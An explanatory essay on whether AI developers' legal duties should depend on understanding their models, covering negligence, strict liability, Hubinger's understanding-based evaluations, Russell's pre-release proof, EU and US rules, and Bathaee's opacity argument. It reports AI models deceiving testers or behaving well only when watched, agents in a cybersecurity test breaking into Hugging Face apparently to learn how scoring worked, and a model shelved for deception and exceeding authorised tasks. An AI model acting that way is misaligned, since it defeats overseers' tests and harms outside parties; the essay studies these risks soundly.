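# Should an AI developer's legal duties depend on how well it understands its model?

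## What it means to tie a legal duty to understanding

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind develop artificial intelligence (AI) models, which are large mathematical functions that turn an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer. Their engineers know how to produce these models but can explain only part of what goes on inside them. Understanding here means a developer's ability to say, with evidence, what its model will do and why. Some proposals would forbid a developer to release a model until it can show that it understands the model, or would make it pay more for harm if it cannot. Older legal doctrines often do the opposite and impose the most liability on a defendant who knew of a danger and went ahead.

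### How developers can build a model they cannot explain

In ordinary software, programmers write the instructions, such as those that let a delivery app's customers tip the driver. A language model instead learns its abilities through training, which the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan describes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Engineers gather an enormous body of text and choose an architecture, the high-level plan that organises the model's numbers. These numbers, called weights, start out more or less random. A learning algorithm then feeds the model text such as "The cat sat on a", compares its guess for the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights to make the next guess slightly better. It repeats this until the guesses are reliable. In later rounds, the algorithm adjusts the weights towards answers that human raters prefer, or towards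 reasoning that reaches correct answers in mathematics and coding.

Nobody chooses the value of any weight in a model, so a developer can describe the whole training process and still not know what the finished weights do. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, borrows a colleague's phrase to say that such systems are "grown more than they are built". A model contains billions of numbers that plainly compute something useful, but no line of code that someone could check for dangerous advice. Developers may also still not know everything a model can do when they release it. Ramakrishnan points out that a little extra training or added software can make a model much better at a task, and that the most effective ways to draw out its abilities may be discovered only after outsiders have it.

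### Three kinds of evidence

Suppose a man with epilepsy asks a chatbot how to stop taking the daily drug that prevents his seizures. The chatbot gives him a schedule for reducing the dose and does not tell him to see a doctor. He follows the schedule, has a seizure, and is left with an $80,000 hospital bill.

People have brought complaints like the invented patient's to court. In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan sued OpenAI in California. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports their allegation that ChatGPT designed a tapering schedule for the anti-seizure drug that was keeping their daughter alive. They say she went from 400 milligrams a day to zero. They claim this contributed to her death, which no court had tested when EconoTimes published *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*. Three months earlier a former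 pastor in Florida had sued the company over a life-threatening blood clot in his lung, alleging that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. OpenAI says the chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals.

Before release, the developer in the invented case could have asked the model thousands of questions about stopping medication and counted the dangerous answers. That would have raised its evaluation coverage, the share of relevant risks, uses and conditions for which it has tested the model. A developer that has tested questions about seizure drugs, antidepressants and insulin, in both short and long conversations, has better coverage than one that tested single questions about painkillers. Length matters because, as Ramakrishnan notes, a model's safeguards may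 degrade as a conversation goes on. He also observes that most publicly disclosed testing has concerned catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that commitments on child safety and mental health came later. A developer could therefore have tested its model extensively without ever asking it about epilepsy drugs.

Successful prediction is another kind of evidence that a developer understands its model. Suppose the engineers predict in writing that the model will refuse to draw up a schedule in 99 of 100 conversations where the user claims to be a nurse, and then run the 100 conversations. If the model refuses 99 times, they have shown some grasp of how it behaves in conditions they had not yet tested. If it refuses 60 times, they have learned that they did not understand it, which they could not have learned from the count alone. Engineers who predict the model's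 behavior well on ordinary questions may still fail to predict it in the rare conversation that ends in a lawsuit.

Interpretability evidence, which comes from a model's internal workings and not only its outputs, bears on why a model behaves as it does, while tests and forecasts concern only the behavior. Amodei writes that when someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, researchers can trace an internal pattern for "Dallas" setting off one for "Texas", which together with "capital" sets off "Austin". He also describes an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in a task, and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. In the epilepsy case, such tools might show whether the model had represented the danger of stopping the drug internally but still gave its answer,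 or had never connected the drug with seizures. The patient's transcript would look the same in both cases, but each would need a different repair. People disagree about how well anyone can yet measure understanding from such evidence.

### The legal terms

Suppose the patient sues. His claim falls under tort law, the body of rules on remedying harm, which in the United States is mostly state law that judges have built up case by case. Ramakrishnan writes that the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law is negligence: liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists what a plaintiff must ordinarily prove:

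- the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty;
- the defendant breached it;
- the plaintiff suffered an injury that the law recognises;
- the breach caused the injury.

Bodily injury is the standard harm in a negligence case, and courts now define the duty of care broadly, so the parties would probably dispute breach and causation. They would argue about whether the developer skipped a test or safeguard that a reasonable developer would have used, and whether the patient would have stopped the drug anyway.

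Reasonable care is an objective standard, which already limits what a developer can gain from ignorance. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), the law professor Bryan Choi explains that a developer cannot excuse itself by pleading ignorance of a commonly used technique. Following industry practice is no defence if the whole industry lags behind acceptable precautions. But the law would not expect a developer to use cutting-edge research that is not yet well established, so a developer may not be negligent for failing to use newer interpretability methods. Choi also gives little weight to the argument that nobody could have foreseen the particular answer a model gave. If the general kind of harm was foreseeable, a developer that releases a volatile system without proper controls is probably still responsible.

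The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is thin. In a negligence suit it rests on the patient, who must show that his claim is more likely than not to be true. Much of the evidence about what the developer tested will be in the developer's files. Ramakrishnan expects that plaintiffs in egregious cases will usually find enough evidence, but that the cost of finding it will lower their settlements and may stop some from suing. He proposes that when a model has clearly malfunctioned, courts should let a jury infer carelessness from the malfunction alone. A more aggressive version would make the developer prove that it took care, so gaps in the record would hurt the developer instead of the patient.

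Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for harm even if it took reasonable care. The best-known form is products liability, which lets a person injured by a defective product recover damages from a commercial seller without proving carelessness. The patient would still have to show that the chatbot was defective and that the defect caused his seizure. He would also have to persuade the court that a chatbot is a product, and Ramakrishnan reports that no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. The label "strict" can also mislead because, according to Choi, courts now decide most products liability questions by standards of reasonableness much like those of negligence.

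A legal duty can depend on what a developer actually knew or on what it should have known. If one of its engineers had read a test log in which the model wrote tapering schedules for seizure drugs, the developer would have actual knowledge of the risk. If nobody had run the test but any competent developer would have, a court might find constructive knowledge, which US Law Essentials' *What is constructive knowledge?* explains as a legal presumption that a person knows what he should have known. Courts have a separate doctrine, wilful blindness, for people who deliberately avoid confirming what they believe is probably true. New York's commercial code limits "knowledge" to actual knowledge, while "notice" also covers facts that a person has reason to know from the circumstances (New York State Senate, *Notice; Knowledge*, 2014). That section governs commercial dealings, not injuries. But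 if an AI statute based liability on what a developer "knows", a firm that never ran the test could escape liability, whereas a statute that used "notice" in New York's sense might make that firm liable.

Recklessness lies between negligence and intent. Rapp's *The Wreckage of Recklessness* quotes the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, which defines it as conscious disregard of a substantial risk of serious harm. Rapp adds that courts have never interpreted the key elements of this definition consistently. One difficulty is whether the defendant must have been aware of the risk. In *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994), as quoted by the legal research service Alexi, the Supreme Court said that criminal law generally requires awareness, whereas civil law generally also covers a risk "so obvious that it should be known". A manager who reads the test log and releases the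 chatbot unchanged could be reckless in either sense, but a developer that never tested could be reckless only in the civil sense, and only if the danger was obvious enough.

The difference affects which damages the patient can recover. Compensatory damages cover his losses, here the $80,000 plus an amount for pain and suffering. Punitive damages are meant to punish and deter, and the Congressional Research Service describes them as reserved for particularly egregious behaviour. California also requires stronger proof for them. Shouse Law Group, a California law firm, summarises the test for reckless conduct as clear and convincing proof of "despicable" conduct in conscious disregard of others' safety. The test log might help the patient prove ordinary carelessness, but he could also do that by showing that a reasonable developer would have tested. Proving conscious disregard is much harder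 without evidence, such as the log, that somebody knew of the risk.

### Permission and liability

Choi mentions a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody. The driver may get a ticket, but has not committed negligence, because negligence requires an injury. The ticket enforces a rule about how people may drive, which applies whether or not anyone is hurt.

A rule about releasing AI models can require permission beforehand or impose liability afterward. Under a permission rule, the developer must meet some condition before release, typically by satisfying a regulator, and breaks the law if it releases the model without doing so, even if the model never hurts anyone. Under a liability rule, the developer may release any model it likes, and what it understood comes up only if someone sues over harm. The burden of proof usually differs too, since an applicant for permission must show that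 it meets the condition, while a plaintiff must show that the developer did wrong.

The United States currently relies mainly on liability. Ramakrishnan calls the advance regulation of these models "anemic", though California and New York now require developers of the most advanced models to disclose their precautions against certain kinds of dangerous misuse. Lawmakers can also combine liability with advance regulation. Ramakrishnan cites a 2016 proposal by the legal scholar Matthew Scherer, under which strict liability would ordinarily apply to AI that a dedicated agency had not certified as safe. A safe harbour, which protects developers from liability if they meet stated conditions, is a similar hybrid.

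Release is also a more final deadline for some models than for others. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can watch for tapering schedules after launch and retrain the model when it finds them. Once it has published the weights, it can no longer monitor the downloaded copies or correct problems in them that it failed to understand beforehand.

### Five rules

The positions in this debate come down to five rules, and each would treat the epilepsy case differently.

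1. No release without understanding. This is a permission rule. Unless the developer can show beforehand that it understands its model, the chatbot stays off the market and the patient never sees the schedule.
2. More liability for opaque models. The developer may release the chatbot, but the less it can explain about the model, the more it pays the patient, or the harder it finds it to defend the suit.
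3. More liability for known risks. Under a known-risk rule, the developer is liable, or liable for more, only if it knew that the model gave out such schedules. Punitive damages for conscious disregard work roughly like this.
4. Liability regardless of knowledge. The developer pays for the patient's injury whatever it knew and however careful it was.
5. A duty to investigate. The developer must look for risks, whatever it already knows. Its wrong would lie in never having checked how the model handles questions about medication, and a lawmaker could attach the penalty before anyone is hurt or after.

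The rules on opaque models and on known risks both make liability depend on what the developer knows, but in opposite directions. Suppose two developers release equally dangerous chatbots. One has never tested questions about seizure drugs. The other has run 1,000 such conversations, found 30 dangerous schedules, and released the model anyway. If liability rises with opacity, the first developer pays more because it did not test. If liability rises with knowledge of the risk, a patient can use the 30 schedules as evidence against the second developer, while the first has no such log to hand over. Under strict liability, both would owe the same amount for the same harm.

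The two rules do not always conflict. A developer can know of a particular danger in a model that it otherwise cannot explain, and then both rules count against it. If a known-risk rule also covers what a developer should have known (constructive knowledge), not testing protects a developer only if a reasonable developer would not have run the test either.

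## The case for permitting release only when the developer understands the model

A developer can test its chatbot with thousands of questions about seizure drugs, but the results protect patients only if the chatbot will answer patients the same way. That is a fair assumption for ordinary mistakes, because a model that never learned that stopping these drugs is dangerous will make the same error with a tester as with a patient. The main argument for making understanding a condition of release concerns models that would answer patients differently from testers.

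### Why a model that passes its tests may still be dangerous

In the blog post *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger considers a model that tries to deceive its testers. Such a model might have aims that its developer did not intend, and behave well only while it is being watched. Or it might have no hidden aims and be imitating what it predicts a deceptive AI would do. In both cases, a good test score would be little evidence of how the model will behave after release.

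Hubinger thinks tests of what a model can do, such as whether it can copy itself to other computers, will probably work, because a developer can train the model on the task and see how well it does. A model that hid its ability would score badly, and the training would push it towards scoring well. But, as one reader of the post pointed out, a model that only pretends to be well behaved already scores well, so training does nothing to change it. Hubinger made the same distinction a few months later in *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), arguing that judging a model's aims would probably take more than watching its behaviour.

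Hubinger thinks it could be harder to check that a finished model is honest than to train an honest one. An examiner has to detect deception that a capable model is trying to hide, while a developer that prevents deception from arising during training may never face such a model. He fears that the field will settle for audits in which outsiders question the model but see neither its internals nor the copies saved during training. Once passing those audits counted as being safe, companies would have almost no reason to work on preventing deception.

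Hubinger would examine the developer as well as the model. The developer would have to show what sort of model its training had produced, and why, and examiners would judge its reasons. The more capable the model was on ordinary tests, the more the developer would have to show. A company with a weak chatbot might have to show very little, while a company whose model could break into a power grid's computers would need good evidence that the model was not hiding anything.

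He leaves the method open. Interpretability evidence would be one way to meet the standard, but he says he is not asking for it in particular, and a well-supported account of why the training should produce an honest model could also count. He wants the standard to cover the worst case as well as typical conversations. He would also keep behavioural tests, which catch many failures and might reveal the first clear example of a deceptive model for researchers to study.

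Hubinger proposes a standard rather than a law, and does not say who would enforce it. He also concedes that nobody knows what proof of understanding would look like, and he is not sure anyone has yet understood a model well enough to catch its dangerous failures. In a comment under the post, he suggests a weaker standard if AI improves slowly, under which developers would have to explain each failure after it happened. In the epilepsy case, the developer could release the chatbot, but after the seizure it would have to explain exactly why the model left out the warning. Hubinger considers that a high bar, though he expects some failures will eventually be impossible to recover from.

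The argument depends on whether models work against their testers. Amodei wrote in April 2025 that experiments had produced models that lied, but only after somewhat artificial training, and that nobody had solid real-world evidence of models deceiving people to gain power. The evidence has since become more worrying. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (October 2026) refers to "numerous incidents" of AI agents going rogue and hacking other companies. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), found that about 700 agents joined the attack and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. That is not the same as concealing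 a hidden aim, but examiners can no longer assume that a model won't interfere with its test.

Hubinger's argument is much weaker in the epilepsy case if the chatbot is simply mistaken about the drug. Broader testing would have protected the patient just as well as understanding how the model works internally. Anyone who wants to require understanding for ordinary consumer chatbots needs another reason, perhaps that no developer can test every drug in every kind of conversation.

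### What Russell and Amodei would put into law

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues for a similar rule that puts the burden of proof on the developer. In *Written Testimony* (2023), he told a Senate subcommittee that providers of nuclear power, aviation, medicines and even sandwiches must show that their products meet specified safety criteria before selling them. "If that's not possible, so be it," he wrote. *Affirmative safety* (2024) draws the same lesson from high-risk industries with mature risk management. Such a rule reverses the burden of proof in a negligence suit. When the evidence is thin, the decision goes against the developer, and it is made before anyone uses the model.

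In his July 2023 testimony, he called for licensing providers, registering AI systems and possibly large training runs, and creating an agency that could write rules faster than Congress. Providers would have to withdraw a system immediately if it copied itself, broke into other computers or defamed real people. They would also have to show that they could shut down the system and every copy of it. That September, Fortune (2023) reported that he wanted to fine developers 10% of their annual revenue for breaking such rules.

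Removing a system once it has misbehaved is still a penalty after the fact. By December, Russell (2023) was asking in *Written Statement* for proof before release that a system would not cross these "red lines", which now included divulging classified information. Under his proposal, each copy of a model with published weights would have to register itself and carry code that lets a regulator shut it down.

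Neither document requires a developer to explain its model. But Russell also describes large language models as black boxes, and it is hard to see how anyone could prove that a black box will never defame a real person. Tests can show only that it has not done so yet. In practice, then, his rule would seem to require developers to understand their models, or at least the forbidden behaviours. He expects the rule to push developers to research how to make AI predictable and controllable.

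Russell acknowledges that the law could specify little. In July he told the senators that nobody knew how to write a criterion that would prohibit only the systems posing an existential risk, and in December he called "safe" too ill-defined to serve as a requirement. A model that respected all his red lines could still do harm. He complains that OpenAI's advice to avoid high-stakes uses leaves the burden on users, but his red lines don't cover dangerous medical advice, so a chatbot that wrote drug-tapering schedules could in principle pass. His comparison with medicines also gives limited support to requiring developers to understand their models, since regulators approve some drugs without knowing how they work.

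Amodei shares much of the worry but would not write it into law in this form. He thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considers it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. Like Hubinger, he doubts that questioning a model can expose deceit, and he compares it to asking people whether they are terrorists.

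Yet Amodei opposes making interpretability tests compulsory, "at least at this stage", because it is not clear what a law should tell companies to do. He would instead make them disclose their safety and security practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. A developer that used no interpretability could apparently say so and release its model anyway. Amodei hopes disclosure would let companies learn from one another and show the public which companies behave more responsibly. He also supports limits on chip exports to China, partly because a lead of a year or two could give interpretability time to mature. In 2025 he expected a reliable diagnostic tool within five to ten years.

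Amodei also argues in his essay that interpretability can serve as an independent check only if developers avoid training their models to do well on it. He does not apply this point to law, but it suggests a danger in a compulsory test. A company that could not sell its most valuable product until the model passed an interpretability test would have a strong incentive to train the model to pass, and the regulator would then learn less from the result.

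The law already requires explanations for some uses of AI. Amodei mentions mortgage assessments, where lenders must be able to explain their decisions, so the opacity of AI models is a legal barrier to using them. That requirement restricts one use without taking the model off the market. A legislature could treat medical dosing the same way. Such a rule would have kept the chatbot from giving the patient a dosing schedule but still let it help someone else with a cover letter.

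### How close current rules and drafts come

The European Union comes closest to rewarding developers for knowing their models well, through its July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies can voluntarily use the code to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and the experts who drafted it assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies.

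Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company that has signed the code must complete a full risk assessment before it puts such a model on the market. It identifies the large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control, and analyses each one. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it has set out itself, and reports to the EU's AI Office. Normally it must also have independent outsiders evaluate the model.

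The company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. As the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains, such a model is also exempt from the duty to publish summaries of the safety documents. The reference model must either have been through the full assessment or have been on the market before the code appeared. There must be no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable, and the company must have "sufficient visibility" into its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The new model then has to meet three conditions for the risk in question:

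- the company foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm;
- it scores no higher than the reference model, give or take a negligible margin, on quick tests of general and dangerous abilities;
- there are no known differences that could foreseeably make it materially riskier, and no other reasonable grounds to think it is.

The code's "sufficient visibility" condition ensures that a company has access to information about the reference model, not that it can explain the model. The code presumes that the condition is met for every model the company developed itself, but Hubinger's main complaint is that developers do not understand the models they have developed. The comparison with the reference model also relies largely on test scores.

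The condition about "known" differences might also favour a company that had not looked hard for them. The drafters partly dealt with this by requiring a safety margin wide enough to allow for missing information and measurement errors, so a company that knows less must leave a wider margin. Elsewhere the chapter lists a lack of explainability among the possible sources of risk, and it directs evaluators to minimise the chance that the model deceives them. A company that has signed must therefore take opacity into account, but it can still release a model it cannot explain.

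A draft under negotiation in the US Senate would give the government direct power to block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report of 11 September 2026. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The senators were also debating whether the commerce secretary could request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

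As reported, the draft would let a model go on sale unless the government objected. A company might have to produce evidence about its precautions, but the reported terms do not mention whether it understands the model. Officials could perhaps treat a developer's inability to explain a dangerous behaviour as a sign of poor precautions, but that would depend on wording nobody had published. The negotiators were still arguing over who would run the safety tests. Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models.

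Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, said that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had led the subcommittee that heard Russell testify in 2023, were meanwhile pressing for a vote on their own AI bill.

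Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained in October 2026, would make a release harder to block. As TechSpot describes it, the government could act only against a model that could cause at least $1 billion of damage or kill or seriously injure about 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the evaluators stayed independent. An evaluator that found such a danger would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. The department would then have to take the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to stop the release.

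This draft also lets a company release a model without evidence in its favour. If evaluators find nothing alarming in a model that nobody can explain, the company may release it, whereas Russell would keep it off the market until the company had proved its case. The draft is consistent with Amodei's essay, since neither makes understanding a legal condition. It would not cover the chatbot in the epilepsy case, because one patient's injury is far below the threshold.

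A company can also hold back a model without a regulator's order. In September 2026 OpenAI voluntarily shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal had reported increased deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI based its decision on these test results, not on an inability to explain the model. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

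The episode is some evidence against Hubinger's pessimism, since tests did detect deception and OpenAI acted on the results. It is not conclusive, because a model that successfully deceived its testers would not have produced those results. OpenAI had also set the standard itself and could have lowered it, so the episode is little evidence of what the company would do under greater commercial pressure, or what a less cautious company would do.

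### Whether the rule would ban better models

The lawyer Yavar Bathaee raised the main objections in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018), several years before ChatGPT. Bathaee argues against any law that sets a minimum level of transparency for AI. Neural networks may become harder to understand as they become more complex. If better performance requires more complexity, a transparency rule amounts to "a prohibition on improvement" or an invitation to get around the law. Regulators would also end up judging designs, and a company might have to choose a smaller, simpler network that worked less well because officials could understand it more easily. The cost of complying would also keep out new firms. Bathaee compares AI with banking, where founding a bank can take a year or more and requires permission from at least two authorities.

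He objects to writing a required degree of transparency into the rules. He accepts, though, that the law may need to govern how much care developers take, what constraints they put on an AI's conduct and how much risk they impose on others.

Hubinger's version avoids part of the complaint about design. It would test what the developer knows about the model, however the developer learned it, whereas Bathaee's concerns a property of the model itself. A regulator would not have to decide how many layers a network may have. But it would still have to decide whether the developer's explanation was good enough, and officials who cannot judge a design may be no better at judging an explanation of one.

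How much the law would hinder new firms depends on whom it covers. The EU's safety chapter and the Senate draft concern only the most advanced models, so a start-up that builds a scheduling app on somebody else's model would not have to prove anything about how that model works inside. Russell points out that roughly 50,000 new restaurants open in America every year, even though restaurants there need about ten kinds of permit. But restaurant permits are a poor guide to the cost of an interpretability team, and the law could come to cover more firms. The EU presumes that a model falls under its strictest duties if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The drafters of the safety chapter warned that hundreds of models might pass that threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to update it.

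A requirement to understand models would help some companies more than others, even among the largest. Amodei writes that Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into a "unique advantage" in industries that value explanations, and he urges competitors who dislike this to invest more in it themselves. A law that required interpretability evidence specifically would strengthen that advantage. Hubinger's openness to different methods would reduce the problem, provided that regulators actually accepted other kinds of evidence.

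The evidence so far for Bathaee's claim that the rule would prohibit better models is mixed. He was too pessimistic if he thought that only simpler networks could become more transparent. Amodei reports that Anthropic identified more than 30 million concepts in its commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet without simplifying it first. But he also thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case those 30 million would be at most 3% of the total, and larger models are more complicated still. A law requiring anything close to full understanding would have kept all of these models off the market.

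Russell accepts that result. In his view, a model that performs well on average is not better if its provider cannot show that it stays within the limits, and he thinks developers would work harder on the problem if they could not sell their products until they had solved it. Hubinger's sliding scale would reduce the loss by barely restricting weaker models, but it would be strictest for the most capable ones, which Bathaee did not want to lose. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends largely on how likely one thinks it is that a model could pass every test and still cause a catastrophe. Amodei takes that possibility seriously, but he doubts that governments could make companies wait at all, given the money at stake.

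## The case for heavier liability when a model is opaque

Bathaee would let companies release opaque AI but make it easier to hold them liable for the harm it does. In 2018, he worried that in many kinds of cases under American law, a defendant could escape liability because nobody could have predicted what its system would do.

### How opacity can excuse a defendant

Suppose a bank gives an AI trading program the sole goal of making as much money as possible. The program learns to place large orders and cancel them once the price has moved, an illegal practice called spoofing. To win a private claim for manipulating a commodity market, a plaintiff must show that the trader meant to influence prices. Bathaee cites a court ruling that a trader's knowledge that its actions might affect the market was not enough.

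That dispute was about high-speed programs with hand-written rules, which an investigator could at least read for signs of what the programmer wanted. A program that has learned from data contains no such rules. The bank wanted profit, which is legal, and perhaps nobody there intended the spoofing or knew about it.

Discrimination claims face the same difficulty. Someone who challenges a government decision as racially biased under the US Constitution must show that the bias was intentional, often before seeing the other side's evidence. If a judge relies on a sentencing program that has absorbed bias from old cases, there may be no one who intended the bias. A court could then dismiss the claim before any expert has examined the program.

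Negligence requires that a reasonable person could have foreseen the harm. Bathaee argues that if even the creator cannot foresee what a system will do, a reasonable person cannot either. This is less convincing for chatbots. Choi's view, that it is enough to foresee the general kind of harm, seems closer to how a court would reason. A developer can know that people will ask about medicines and that some answers will be wrong without predicting a particular schedule for tapering off a drug. Bathaee's problem is more serious for claims such as securities fraud, which, unlike negligence, require scienter, meaning guilty knowledge or intent.

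He also distinguishes "strong" black boxes from "weak" ones. Nobody can find out how a strong black box reached a decision or which information affected the decision. Experts can probe a weak one and roughly rank the factors it uses, so the legal tests still partly work.

### Bathaee's sliding scale

Bathaee would adjust these tests according to how well people can explain the system, how closely a person supervises it and, when it acts alone, what is at stake.

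| How the system is used | If people can explain it | If it is opaque |
|---|---|---|
| A person makes the final decision | The ordinary tests of intent and foreseeability apply | The court asks whether the person was justified in relying on it |
| It acts alone, with lower stakes | The court asks whether its creator or user took reasonable care | Using it without understanding it may be enough to prove carelessness |
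| It acts alone, with high stakes | The creator or user is liable much as an employer is for an employee | The same rule applies, and opacity is no excuse |

Bathaee illustrates supervised use with a financial institution that has an AI appraise homes, then packages the mortgages and sells them to investors. The appraisals turn out to be wrong. If the institution ignored an absurd valuation or an obvious bias in the data, or never set up a reasonable way to test the system, Bathaee thinks that continuing to rely on it could be evidence of wilful blindness, or of recklessness serious enough to count as scienter.

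The institution might not have known that any particular appraisal was wrong, but it knew that it could not check how the system worked and that investors would depend on the results. It was at fault for relying on the system anyway. Warning signs make the case much stronger. A trader who sees a program repeatedly placing and cancelling orders has a weaker defence than one who has seen nothing odd. He has reason to suspect spoofing, and may be wilfully blind if he does nothing to monitor or limit the program.

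For systems that act alone, Bathaee borrows from the law on employers, who can be liable for carelessly hiring, training or supervising someone. A court would ask whether the company took similar care in designing, testing and monitoring its AI. He would also change the foreseeability test to ask whether harm was a foreseeable result of letting an opaque system act alone, even if nobody could have foreseen the particular harm that occurred.

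He accepts that his rule amounts to strict liability in high-stakes settings, such as a medical procedure or a closely connected financial market. That is hard to reconcile with his rejection of strict liability as a general rule, which rests partly on the argument that developers can't take precautions against harm they can't predict. He answers that a company that uses an unpredictable system in a dangerous setting should bear the risk. But a company can also choose not to use such a system where the stakes are lower, so his distinction between the two settings really depends on his concern that broad liability would discourage useful AI where it does little harm.

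The scale also does little to distinguish among today's chatbot developers. Their models are all largely opaque and answer most questions without anyone checking the reply, so nearly all the developers would fall under the same rule. A developer that could explain a tenth of its model might be treated no better than one that could explain none of it. Courts could treat opacity as a matter of degree, in line with the distinction between weak and strong black boxes, but Bathaee offers no way to measure it.

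### How EU law helps people prove a claim

The European Union has had common rules on defective products since 1985 and updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, even if it runs on the company's own servers. Producers are liable even when they are not at fault, though they have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is difficult when the product is an opaque model.

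The directive therefore lets claimants who present enough facts to make a claim plausible ask the court to order the producer to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets. It can also require the producer to present the evidence in an easily understood form.

The court must presume that the product was defective if the producer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the claimant has established a defect and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.

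A further presumption applies when the technology is so complex that, even after disclosure, a claimant would find it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link. The claimant then needs to show only that the disputed point is likely, a much lower standard than the near certainty that courts in some countries normally require. The directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example, and mentions claimants who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The producer can rebut any of these presumptions.

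ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The directive covers only products released after that date, so a chatbot released in November 2026 stays under the old rules unless its developer later changes it substantially. ActuIA also notes that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses.

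Developers may argue that a chatbot's answer is not a product. The new directive's preamble says that information is not a product, and in *Krone* (2021) the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not defective merely because it had printed wrong health advice. A claimant could reply that the defect is in the software that generated the answer. Courts have yet to decide this under the directive.

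The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. For high-risk systems, a defendant could have avoided that presumption by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the causal link. That would have given companies a reason to make their systems easier for outsiders to examine.

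The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. In a European Parliament debate in October 2026, the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal a big mistake, while Arba Kokalari of the centre-right said that the AI Act already provided a full rulebook. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants a new act that also covers testing and development. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes a growing debate over who is responsible when an AI agent causes harm before it goes on sale. The Product Liability Directive would not obviously help a company such as Hugging Face, which AI agents attacked while taking a test.

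### Why Ramakrishnan would judge the behaviour

Ramakrishnan thinks scholars such as Bathaee exaggerate the black-box problem. He argues that courts can judge the maker of a self-driving car or other narrow system without looking inside its algorithm, just as they can judge a careless person without neuroscience. The evidence available for AI is similar to what courts already use in other cases. In a car design case, they look at the manufacturer's policies, its decision to release the car and the fatality rate. In a negligent hiring case, they look at accident rates and how well the employer trained its staff.

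Developers' defences so far support him. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer answered a claim about a model's dangerous behaviour by saying that nobody could have predicted or prevented it. One suit concerns Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him. OpenAI responded that it had tested the model thoroughly, including on mental health, and that the model had passed. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer that claimed to be helpless would risk punitive damages. California has also barred defendants from using an AI's autonomy as a defence.

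But the comparison with the human mind answers only the part of Bathaee's argument about negligence, where the court asks what a reasonable developer would have done. When the law requires intent, courts usually infer it from what people wrote and did. The bank's emails might show only that it wanted to make money, and the trading program has no emails from which a court could infer intent.

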